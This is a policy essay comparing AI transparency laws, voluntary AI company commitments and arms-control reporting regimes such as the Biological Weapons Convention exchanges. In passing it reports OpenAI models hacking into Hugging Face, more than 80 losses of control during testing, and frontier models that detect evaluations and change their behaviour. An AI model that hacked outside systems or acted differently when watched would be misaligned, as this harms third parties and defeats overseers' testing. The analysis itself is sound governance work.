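The 2023 White House commitments included bug bounties, which are rewards for outsiders who find flaws. According to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year later, the programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta technically met this commitment but excluded jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked the companies' safety work, said the wording was so vague that a bounty excluding many problems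 with models arguably complied. A percentage score for compliance would count all three companies as having kept this commitment.

Defenders of shallow first steps accept much of this but reply that deeper commitments can follow, as they did with ozone. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed states to little more than research and exchanging information, and two years later the Montreal Protocol set limits on ozone-depleting chemicals. Several people told Transformer that voluntary commitments had similarly given policymakers a quick look at how a policy might work in practice. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, gives them some support. In it, lawmakers noted that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, and then made publication compulsory because not all of them reported consistently.

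It's hard to tell from this whether the shallow step caused the deeper one. Scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in the same year as the Vienna Convention, and that discovery would have pushed governments towards limits anyway. SB 53 is also shallower than it looks. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, described the law's requirements as "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it" (quoted in Nolan (2026), *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). A company that must obey its own plan has a reason to write an undemanding one.

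### Laws that require reports

Many sceptics want legislatures to make reporting mandatory. Three laws do this for frontier developers, and Illinois has passed a similar one.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Developers of general-purpose models; heavier duties for "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations |
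| To the public | Safety framework; a report with each new model | Same | Summaries of the framework and model reports where needed, under the code |
| To the government | Summaries of risk assessments of internal use, normally every three months, to the Office of Emergency Services | Same, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Notice within two weeks of meeting the threshold; under the code, a framework and a report on each model, to the AI Office |
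| Incidents | Within 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 72 hours; 24 hours for the same risk | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026; older models have until August 2027 |

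New York's law follows California's closely, often word for word, but is stricter in places. California gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. Under New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the 72-hour reporting deadline starts running as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a slow internal investigation doesn't delay the deadline. A developer in New York must also file a statement naming its main owners and contacts, and renew it every two years. The amended act gives the Department of Financial Services broad powers to make and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so the department could later require more of developers.

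The same amendments made the maximum penalties ten times smaller. A first violation could originally have cost a developer $10 million and each later one $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

The EU's AI Act has a voluntary code of practice. Developers that sign the code can use it to show compliance with the Act, and others must show compliance some other way. In 2025 Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

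Suppose a false statement about a model is worth $50 million to a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue. A single $1 million fine in California wouldn't deter the company from lying, even if exposure were certain. Europe's maximum fine would be about $600 million, enough to deter it if the chance of exposure were above one in twelve. This comparison overstates the deterrent in Europe, because regulators seldom impose the maximum, and understates it in California, which may count several violations and where exposure would also damage the company's reputation.

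The computing threshold that brings a model under the American laws may be too high. Anthropic's chief architect put most of the Claude models released in 2026 below 10^26 operations. If California counts the same way, a developer needn't publish the required report with those models, or report incidents involving them. But California adds the computing used in later training to that of the original run, which may bring some models back under its law. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027 whether to change the definition.

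These state laws could also lose force if the federal government acts. Federal law overrides SB 53 where the two conflict, and President Trump signed an order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws, as CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* notes.

### The first year of enforcement

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" level of cyber risk in its safety framework. The Midas Project said the framework required safeguards against deception and sabotage by models at that level, and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and that this one could not. It admitted that the framework's wording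 was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure such independence, so it relied on substitute tests and expert judgment.

A lawyer at the advocacy group Encode said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. Nolan reported that California's attorney general, the only official who can seek penalties under SB 53, would not confirm or deny an investigation. The dispute shows how much a company can benefit when it writes the rule it has to follow.

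In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and SB 53 did not require a report. The state said the incident did not meet the law's threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law defines a "critical safety incident" so narrowly that an AI system can hack another company without its developer having to tell the state. Theft of a model or loss of control over it counts only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. Other harm counts only if it comes from a catastrophe, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer counts only if the deception materially increases the risk of such a catastrophe and happens outside tests designed to bring it out.

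OpenAI disclosed the attack even though the law did not require it to. This is evidence against the sceptics, because it was the most important incident report of the year. But Hugging Face had already detected the break-in, so an attempt to conceal it would probably have failed. The disclosure is therefore weaker evidence of what a company does when no victim has noticed.

A month later OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing. It wanted developers to monitor for conduct that gets past another organisation's security and compromises its confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, thought the protections might be necessary but objected that the cost would fall hardest on smaller developers and could protect OpenAI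 from competition. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) points out in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI had made a similar argument against state rules a year earlier.

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under older laws, for unfair competition and public nuisance. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing, and it seeks court-ordered changes, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports since July, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered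 Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the case yet.

The European Union's powers have been tested less in public, because the AI Office could not yet use them when European officials were pressing for access to Mythos in the spring of 2026.

### A compulsory report can still be false

A legal duty to report addresses part of the problem Dye described by removing the option of silence, but it does not by itself prevent lying. Readers of a compulsory report still have to judge how likely a violator would be to write the same thing. The law reduces that likelihood only if it raises the penalty for lying or the chance of being caught.

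SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report violations to the attorney general. Developers may remove trade secrets and sensitive security details from what they publish. But they must explain the removals where they can and keep the full text for five years, so investigators could compare the two versions.

The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Such an exception is hard to avoid, since nobody could honestly report on a new technology if every mistake were an offence. But it means the state has to show that a developer who relied on a weak test was unreasonable to do so. Developers must also send the state summaries of "any assessment" of risk from internal use, but a developer that has made no assessment has nothing to summarise. How much it must assess depends largely on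 its own framework.

A developer may sometimes be wrong about its own model. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, contrasts a simple sentencing program with recent frontier models. A court can order the program's owner to disclose how it works, and a statistician can then check it. Recent frontier models can detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour, so a developer may honestly publish a misleading result. Rost offers this as a hypothesis drawn from six cases that he rated alone, and he says they can't separate the effect of more capable AI from that of weaker institutions. Even so, penalties for dishonesty would not correct a developer's honest mistakes.

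For these reasons, some supporters of compulsory reporting treat it as only part of a policy. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi (2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence while the technology is changing too fast for detailed rules. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check the claims. Ziosi calls the law a critical first step, and wants California to strengthen outside assessment and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, likewise defends compulsory transparency as the right place to start.

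In September 2026 California passed two laws that set standards for AI auditors, and one of the laws' authors said that industry could not be left to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. But neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Compulsory registration of auditors was due to start in 2029, although the governor has since ordered the state to bring some deadlines forward by about a year. Varona's *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (2026) reports that in November the state proposed further legislation, including safety standards and continuing oversight of developers.

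For now the state depends heavily on what companies tell it, even in a lawsuit. Bonta's office says it doesn't know the full scope of the problem because OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The complaint's figure of more than 80 losses of control during testing came from OpenAI. Other developers will have noticed that OpenAI counted its incidents, told the state and then saw the number in a complaint against it. A developer that keeps poorer records has less to hand over. Some regulators reduce penalties for those who report themselves, but neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act promises this.

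## Do states report when nothing compels them?

Most exchanges of reports between governments carry no penalty for filing nothing or filing a false report. The closest parallel to AI reporting is the exchange under the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that has banned germ weapons since 1975. A vaccine laboratory can look much like a weapons laboratory, and the treaty has no inspectors to tell them apart.

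### The biological weapons reports

In 1986 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) agreed to exchange information every year to "prevent or reduce the occurrence of ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". Experts from 39 countries met the following spring to design the forms. Members extended the exchange in 1991 and last revised the forms in 2011, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022). The unit, a UN office with three or four staff, collects the reports. Each report covers the previous calendar year and is due by 15 April.

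| Form | What the state reports | History |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A cover sheet, on which the state can mark any form "nothing to declare" or "nothing new to declare" | Added 1991 |
| A, part 1 | Laboratories that meet very high safety standards, with their location and work | Agreed 1986 |
| A, part 2 | National programmes of defence against biological weapons | Added 1991 |
| B | Outbreaks of disease that depart from the normal pattern | Agreed 1986 |
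| C | How the state encourages scientists to publish relevant research | Agreed 1986 |
| D | Contacts between scientists | Agreed 1986, dropped 2011 |
| E | Laws and regulations | Added 1991 |
| F | Past offensive and defensive programmes, back to 1946 | Added 1991 |
| G | Vaccine factories | Added 1991 |

These forms suit the biology of the 1980s better than today's. For *BWC confidence-building measures*, Shearer, Potter and colleagues interviewed 53 experts, and some pointed out that much dangerous research no longer needs a laboratory of the highest safety level. It also needs less space and fewer people than before, so a state can describe its biggest laboratories accurately and leave out the work that would worry its neighbours. News of an outbreak also usually appears online long before the yearly report.

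Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) have found it very hard to update their reporting forms because they decide by consensus. Russia wants states to report military biological work they carry out in other countries and to list factories that make animal vaccines. Several of the experts thought these proposals were politically motivated. One was interested in the information but feared that someone would use it for disinformation. In December 2025, the members' annual meeting could not agree on its rules of procedure and closed on the first of its three days, according to the United Nations' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025). In August 2026, delegates were still arguing about how to handle proposed changes to the reports, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). An AI reporting form that took 15 years to change would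 be useless for most of that time.

### Whether states have to file

The treaty doesn't mention the reports. The argument that members must submit them rests on the 1986 decision, in which members agreed by consensus that they "are to implement" the exchange, and on their description of the measures as politically binding. Some of the experts argued that this gives the reports the same status as other decisions of the treaty's review conferences, such as those on yearly financial contributions, which would make it hard for a member that accepts those decisions to treat the reports as optional.

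Other governments reply that a commitment without legal force is voluntary, whatever it is called. Shearer and colleagues found substantial support for both readings, including among the diplomats who work on the treaty, and think the disagreement probably contributed to low participation. The first reading seems closer to what the members wrote. But a state that doesn't file faces few consequences under either reading. The UN office sends a reminder and publishes statistics on who took part, and other governments may complain.

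Fewer than half the members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) filed their annual report in any year before 2021. The number of reports passed 100 for the first time in 2023 and reached a record 113 in 2024, about 60% of the membership. By 12 September 2025, 108 of 189 members had filed that year's report, and the BWC Implementation Support Unit expected another record (*Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*, 2025). SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats* gives the membership as 190.

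Daniel Feakes, who heads the UN office, told members at a meeting in August 2025 that 63 states had filed in every one of the past six years, according to the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025). He said the number that had never filed had fallen from 62 in 2020 to 35. Only 67 states met the April deadline in 2025, though that was up from 39 in 2020.

Supporters of voluntary reporting can take some encouragement from the growth in participation, which happened without penalties or inspectors and while relations between the major powers were getting worse. But it took 34 years for half the members to file in the same year, and AI developers and governments won't have that long.

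Most of the reports are also closed to the public. A state can restrict its report to other members, and 65% of the states that had filed by August 2025 did. In 2023, only 31 of 104 reports were public, according to Shearer and colleagues. Journalists and independent scientists therefore can't check most reports against other evidence.

Governments with access to the restricted reports mostly don't read them. Feakes described a poll of about 60 officials at a workshop for the people who handle these reports in their own countries. Asked how often they looked at other states' reports, 29% said never, 30% hardly ever, 34% sometimes and only 7% regularly. The sample was small and not fully representative, but these officials are probably more interested in the reports than most. The UN office counts the reports but doesn't analyse them. If hardly anyone reads the reports, a government takes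 little risk by lying in them to deceive its rivals, and honest reporting does little to build confidence.

The reports could be read more, since 77% of those polled saw value in discussing them together. Switzerland has suggested that the UN office compile factual information from the reports so that members can follow trends. Iran wants the office to leave out open sources such as news articles and scientific papers, which would remove the easiest way to notice that a state's report is wrong.

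### What the reports leave out

Shearer and colleagues studied the quality of states' reports as well as participation. The experts widely suspected certain states of deliberately omitting or misrepresenting banned work. They also thought governments were unlikely to report anything incriminating or anything not already available elsewhere. If they are right, the reports may save readers some searching but seldom reveal anything a hostile government wanted to hide.

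Honest mistakes are common too. Governments disagree about what counts as biodefence, and key terms change meaning in translation. An official may not know about every relevant laboratory, especially those run by private companies and universities. Several delegations start from last year's report and update it, which can carry old errors forward. There is no formal process for asking a state about a gap, so a reader who finds one often can't tell whether it is a lie or an oversight.

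The researchers collected opinions and did not audit the reports, so they can't estimate how many are false. Of the 23 interviews with national delegations, 17 were with states that file regularly and only two were with states that rarely or never do, so the study is better evidence about the problems of filing than about why some states don't file.

The diplomats also described a domestic benefit. To complete the forms, officials have to find out which laboratories their country has, who runs them and which laws apply, and several said this showed them gaps in their own controls. This supports the earlier argument that organisations learn about themselves by preparing reports, which can make a report worth writing even if nobody abroad reads it.

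### The programme the Soviet reports concealed

The best-documented test of honesty began with the first reports. Russia says it has taken part every year since 1987, which includes the last years of the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union was then running a secret biological weapons programme. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes five military sites and nearly 50 other institutes and factories, which worked under the cover of the Academy of Sciences, civilian ministries and the pharmaceutical organisation Biopreparat.

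The ban made it harder for the Soviet Union to be honest about its biological programme. According to a paper from CSWMD, a research centre at the US National Defense University, Moscow classified this programme more strictly than its nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union could legally own nuclear weapons, so it could acknowledge them and negotiate over their numbers, but it could not admit to any part of the biological programme without admitting that it was breaking the treaty. A government is therefore least likely to report a capability honestly when it has promised not to have it, which is also when other governments most want to know.

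The reports did not persuade the United States, which in 1984 had accused the Soviet Union of running an offensive programme (U.S. State Department, 2020). Senior scientists who defected in 1989 and 1992 revealed the programme's full scale, which five years of reports had not.

In April 1992 President Boris Yeltsin ordered the programme to stop. That September his deputy foreign minister, Grigory Berdennikov, told reporters that the Soviet Union had violated the treaty and that offensive work had continued from 1946 until March 1992 (Los Angeles Times, 1992). CISSM (2019), a research centre at the University of Maryland, calls this the only case since the Second World War in which a superpower admitted to total violation of an arms control treaty.

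Russia also filed a declaration on the new Form F for past programmes, admitting that it had run an offensive programme and had developed and tested biological agents. It did not admit to a stockpile of weapons, and it said little about the civilian network that the defectors had described. American and British officials thought the declaration incomplete. In a joint statement with them that September, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, Russia said it had closed its testing site, dismantled experimental production lines and halved the staff of its military biological programmes.

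The form that members created in 1991 probably made the admission a little easier by giving a new government a place to confess, but I doubt it caused the admission. Russia filled in the form only after the defections and the fall of the Soviet state, and even then left out much of what others already knew.

Doubts about Russia continued. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* quotes the historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote that outsiders don't know what has happened inside three Russian military laboratories since 1992. According to The Washington Times (2025), the US government's 2025 compliance report said that Russia still had an offensive programme, which had "continued and evolved" from the Soviet one. Russia denies this, and in August 2025 its delegation told other members that it reports more than the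 forms require. Russia is one of the most reliable filers, but if the American accusation is right, it is also the most serious violator. Nearly forty years of reports have not settled whether the accusation is true.

### Arms sales and military budgets

Two other voluntary exchanges cover things that are easier to see. The UN Register of Conventional Arms, created in 1991, collects yearly figures on exports and imports of tanks, warplanes, warships and other heavy weapons. The seller and the buyer can both report the same sale, so readers have a modest check on the figures. Participation peaked at about 126 states in the early 2000s, but in several recent years fewer than half as many took part. Part of the fall came from small states that used to file reports saying they had traded nothing and then stopped filing.

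The older UN report on military spending, which dates from 1980, has done worse. Around 80 states filed at its peak, also in the early 2000s, and in many recent years only about 40 have. Secrecy explains little of this, since most governments publish a defence budget at home. A missing report is therefore poor evidence that a state has something to hide, as the theory of disclosure predicts when states may have several reasons for not reporting.

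A legal duty doesn't reliably make states report on time or transparently. The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, obliges its members to report their arms exports and imports every year. Only 46 members, or 40% of those due to report, filed their 2025 reports on time, according to Blick's *Inquiète, la Suisse observe l'opacité des ventes d'armes*. That is close to the 35% of Biological Weapons Convention members that met their 2025 deadline with no legal duty to report. The Arms Trade Treaty's independent monitor also judged only 23% of the reports expected for 2024 transparent enough, meaning that the state published its report, named its trading partners and gave the number or value of the weapons. That was the lowest share since the treaty took effect.

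### Cyber promises and contact lists

Cyber diplomacy has produced many agreements but little information about weapons. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe adopted 11 voluntary confidence-building measures for cyberspace in 2013 and five more in 2016. Its members share their views on threats, describe their national policies and agree to consult when an incident might cause tension. Each also names officials the others can contact. The organisation's staff test this network by sending messages and seeing who replies, so contact points are among the few things in cyber diplomacy that an outsider can check.

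In 2015, experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed at the UN on 11 voluntary norms for how states behave in cyberspace. Under these norms, for example, states should not damage each other's critical infrastructure, attack the emergency teams that respond to hacking, or knowingly let others use their territory for such attacks. On 23 December that year, the General Assembly called on all members to follow the norms. The same day, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack, which Russia denies carrying out.

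States can report on how they apply these norms through a voluntary survey hosted by UNIDIR. For each norm, they describe their laws, agencies and procedures, which can help them find gaps in their defences and ask for assistance. The survey covers domestic measures, but the worst breaches of the norms happen in other countries' networks. A government that had attacked another country's power grid could still give a truthful and detailed account of its own laws on protecting power grids.

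In May 2024 the UN opened a worldwide directory of contact points, and more than 100 states joined within about a year. Each state can name a diplomat and a technical expert, and UN staff send regular test messages to check whether these contacts answer. Joining requires very little of a state, which is probably why the directory grew so quickly. It could still matter a great deal when one government needs to ask another whether an attack came from its territory.

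The talks that produced the directory ended in July 2025, when states agreed to replace them with a permanent UN mechanism on cyber security. It gives all UN members a single forum with regular meetings and a review every five years, so governments no longer have to keep renegotiating whether to continue the talks. States did not agree to any compulsory reporting. The mechanism works by consensus, as the Biological Weapons Convention does, and may be just as hard to change when a single state objects.

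### What states reveal about their own hacking

Governments are more open about offensive cyber forces than they were 15 years ago. Australia acknowledged in 2016 that it could carry out offensive operations, and Russia's defence minister announced "information operations troops" in 2017. In 2018 the United States published a strategy of "defending forward", which means disrupting attackers in foreign networks before they strike. France published an offensive doctrine the next year. Britain announced its National Cyber Force in 2020 and later described the principles the force follows. China created a separate Cyberspace Force in 2024.

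A rival can learn from such statements that a unit exists, roughly who commands it and when its government thinks it may act. Officials sometimes also confirm an operation, usually afterwards and without details. In 2022 the head of US Cyber Command said his forces had conducted offensive operations in support of Ukraine, but he did not describe them. This kind of disclosure can deter an opponent, or reassure one slightly if the doctrine includes limits, but it doesn't let anyone estimate how much damage the unit could do.

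No state publishes a list of the software flaws it is keeping for attacks or the foreign networks it has already entered. The United States has probably come closest. In 2017 it published its rules for deciding whether to keep a flaw or report it to the software's maker. Years later it reported that its agencies had disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, including ten they had earlier decided to keep. It did not release the number it still held, which can't be inferred from the number disclosed.

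Outsiders have learned most about states' cyber arsenals from leaks. In 2016 and 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency. One tool exploited a Windows flaw that the agency had kept secret for years. In May 2017, the WannaCry attack used that tool to disable computers around the world, including in British hospitals. As with the Soviet biological programme, the important facts came out against the government's wishes. Secrecy is easier to justify for cyber tools than for biological weapons, but it leaves other governments just as uninformed.

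### Military AI

In 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which is not legally binding. More than 50 states have endorsed it, though China and Russia have not. Endorsing states commit to conduct legal reviews of military AI, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, test systems thoroughly, and keep the ability to shut down any system that behaves in unintended ways.

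The declaration calls on states to release "appropriate information" about these measures but sets no form or deadline. Each government therefore decides what is appropriate, and readers can't easily compare governments' disclosures or notice when one has released nothing. The states have met to share practices, which may help those with little experience of testing AI. But most are American allies or partners, so these meetings do little to reduce suspicion between the United States and China, which matters most.

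After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced regular talks with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported that month. The channel could be useful in a case like the break-in at Hugging Face, but only if both governments answer it. In 2023, China's military refused an American hotline call about the Chinese balloon.

The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and accounts of what they agreed differ. President Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to China, the two countries would keep AI "always under human control", the columnist Catherine Thorbecke noted in December. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released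 after the talks contained that agreement.

This makes it unclear what either side can now expect. If China let an AI system choose targets without a human, the United States could accuse it of breaking a commitment, and China could deny having made one. Even the phrase in China's account doesn't specify whether a person must approve each decision or only be able to switch the system off. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi made a narrower agreement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included it in their written accounts of the meeting, so they agree on what was promised, but neither has offered a way to check compliance.

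### Why some governments file and others don't

Capacity seems to matter most for routine reports. Feakes said governments had told his office that they had too few staff, too little technical knowledge, too little time before the deadline, and no one to coordinate the work. In the workshop poll, 42% of the officials had been in the job for only one or two years, and about half said they needed guidance or significant help. The first report is the hardest, because someone has to find all the laboratories. Japan has therefore encouraged new filers to begin with a single form and add others in later years.

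Training appears to help. Between 2022 and August 2025 the UN office ran 55 training events for 1,888 people from 145 member states. Over roughly the same period the number of states that had never filed fell sharply, and nine filed for the first time in 2025. Feakes credits both the outreach and growing interest among members. The pandemic may account for some of that interest, and governments that ask for training are presumably already willing to file. Still, these states look much more like the well-meaning but overstretched governments of the managerial theory than like the Soviet Union. Donors pay for most of the training, and Feakes warned that the progress could reverse if they stopped.

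A named contact point helps, but only if it has some authority. In 2006 the members agreed that each would name a contact point for the reports, and that the UN office would send a reminder at least three months before the deadline. Five years later they noted only a small increase in the share of states filing. One likely reason is that many contact points have no legal power to demand information from other ministries, such as the health ministry, so a reminder doesn't get them what they need to file.

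Figures from the Middle East suggest that routine matters as well. Of the 19 members in the region, 18 have named a contact point, and 12 had filed their yearly report by September 2025. Members are also supposed to report on their compliance at the five-yearly review conference, but only two in the region did so in 2022. The yearly report comes with standard forms, reminders and help. It is also less awkward to answer, so the routine may not explain the whole difference. Attention has an effect too. Guthrie (2025), who has followed these meetings for years, notes a small peak in filing in 2016, when the subject was on the agenda of a review conference, and a dip the year after.

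Reciprocity, the expectation that others will report in return, only partly explains why governments report. If they filed mainly to get information back, more of them would read the reports they receive. The United States and Russia both submit reports under the Biological Weapons Convention while accusing each other of violating it. Reciprocity matters more when a report reveals something of military value. A government loses little by listing its vaccine factories, even if nobody else reports, but few governments will keep describing their missiles to a rival that has stopped describing its own. After Russia suspended its part in the exchange of nuclear weapons data under the New START treaty in 2023, the United States soon withheld its own data in response.

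## Do AI developers keep their voluntary commitments?

Since 2023, AI developers have made voluntary commitments to the White House, to governments at a summit in Seoul, and in their own safety policies. These commitments are public, so anyone can look for evidence that a company kept them. But much of the conduct they cover happens inside the company, and the evidence is often missing.

### The White House commitments of 2023

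Sixteen companies made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Seven signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answers them from what the companies had published by the end of 2024. A company scored a point only if its own documents, rather than leaks or press reports, showed that it had done what the question described.

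| Commitment | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Test models by attacking them, and bring in outsiders to do the same | 3 | 35% |
| Share information about risks with other companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | 3 | 17% or 23% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
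| Report publicly on capabilities, limitations and safety tests | 7 | 64% |
| Study risks to society, and protect privacy and children | 4 | 55% |
| Apply AI to major social problems and help people understand it | 3 | 35% |

OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The mean was 53%, though the abstract Wang and colleagues published in the conference proceedings gives 52%. Small differences between companies mean little. Anthropic, at 80%, was one answer behind OpenAI. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed 76% of the time, whereas two people awarding points at random at the same overall rate would agree about half the time. The researchers settled their disagreements by discussion with their colleagues.

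Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. The abstract gives an average of 17%, with 11 companies at zero, while the detailed results give 23%. The whole difference comes from Palantir, a data analysis company, which has zero in one part of the paper and full marks in another.

A zero means the researchers found no public evidence of compliance, which doesn't prove that the company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company could have excellent security, say nothing about it for good reasons, and score zero. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that for each security question at least one company had published something, so the others could probably say more without making theft easier.

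The commitment on public reporting is therefore the fairest test, because a company that doesn't publish a document it promised has broken the commitment. The average score on it was 64%. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps advertise the models, but only five reported their safety evaluations. Even OpenAI missed two of the seven points, for reporting its model's limitations and the uses the model was suited to.

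Some of the high scores are too generous. Half the companies made no models that produce audio or images, and most of these got the full score for marking such content because they had none to mark. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step because the commitment was too vague for a stricter test.

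The study also can't show whether the pledges changed what the companies did. OpenAI hired outside experts to attack GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, four months before it promised the White House to do this kind of testing. A company may therefore score a point for something it was already doing. To measure the effect of a pledge, a researcher would need to know what the companies did beforehand, or compare them with similar companies that didn't sign.

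The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%. The early group included most of the largest developers, which had the most staff to test models and write reports, so the gap doesn't show that signing early made a company more careful. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were already a better fit for the early signatories' businesses.

It is unclear which models the commitments cover. *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the text the White House published in July, limits promises about particular models to those more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and every other model then on the market. In September the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the signatory's own best, so that companies behind the frontier would be covered too. Both the July and September signatories said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations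 covering "substantially the same issues" came into force. Nobody is responsible for deciding when that has happened, so a company could argue that it is no longer bound because of the laws in California and Europe.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company has fulfilled them, and that companies report on each one, for example six months after signing. They praise Anthropic for a web page that lists its commitments alongside what it has done about them. The page is Anthropic's own account, but it makes specific claims that critics can dispute.

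### The safety frameworks promised in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more demanding promise. Each would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would define the level of severe risk the company considered intolerable, and the company would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. Four more companies joined later.

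A month after the deadline, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. That is a mediocre result, since the commitment required only a document at this stage. Ten of the 12 were original signatories. The six original signatories that had missed the deadline were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute and the Chinese developer Zhipu.

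Still, the Seoul commitments are better evidence than the White House commitments that a pledge can change behaviour. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before the summit, so they would count as compliant even without it. The other seven published theirs afterwards, most within weeks of the Paris deadline.

The deadline had less effect on the documents' quality. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft in February 2025 that applied only to models it was not yet developing. It said it would publish a revised version within three months but did not do so until August.

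In December 2024, 17 Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and Zhipu, signed their own set of voluntary commitments, organised by a Chinese industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them, and be more open about how the models work. Outsiders have found little published evidence of what the companies did next. When the Future of Life Institute, an American advocacy group, graded seven developers on safety in July 2025, DeepSeek and Zhipu both got an F.

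The institute cautioned that Chinese companies rely less on self-governance because China already regulates them. A Chinese developer must file a security assessment with the government before launching a chatbot to the public. The assessment deals largely with prohibited content, but a Chinese company with no public safety framework may still have told its government a fair amount. Foreigners can't tell how much because they don't see the assessments.

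### Late system cards and rewritten frameworks

Under the White House commitments, companies also agreed to publish a report with every significant new model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, a short kind of system card, about three weeks later, saying that the release had been experimental. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was honouring them. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying that the model was not at the frontier and didn't need one. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a model card about six weeks later. In the meantime, safety researchers at rival companies publicly criticised xAI.

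Google and OpenAI did not deny that the document was missing, but they disputed whether the promise applied to that release. They could do this because the promise left them to interpret words like "significant". The three-week delay mattered because people were using the model throughout, and a report on a model's dangers is most useful before people start using it.

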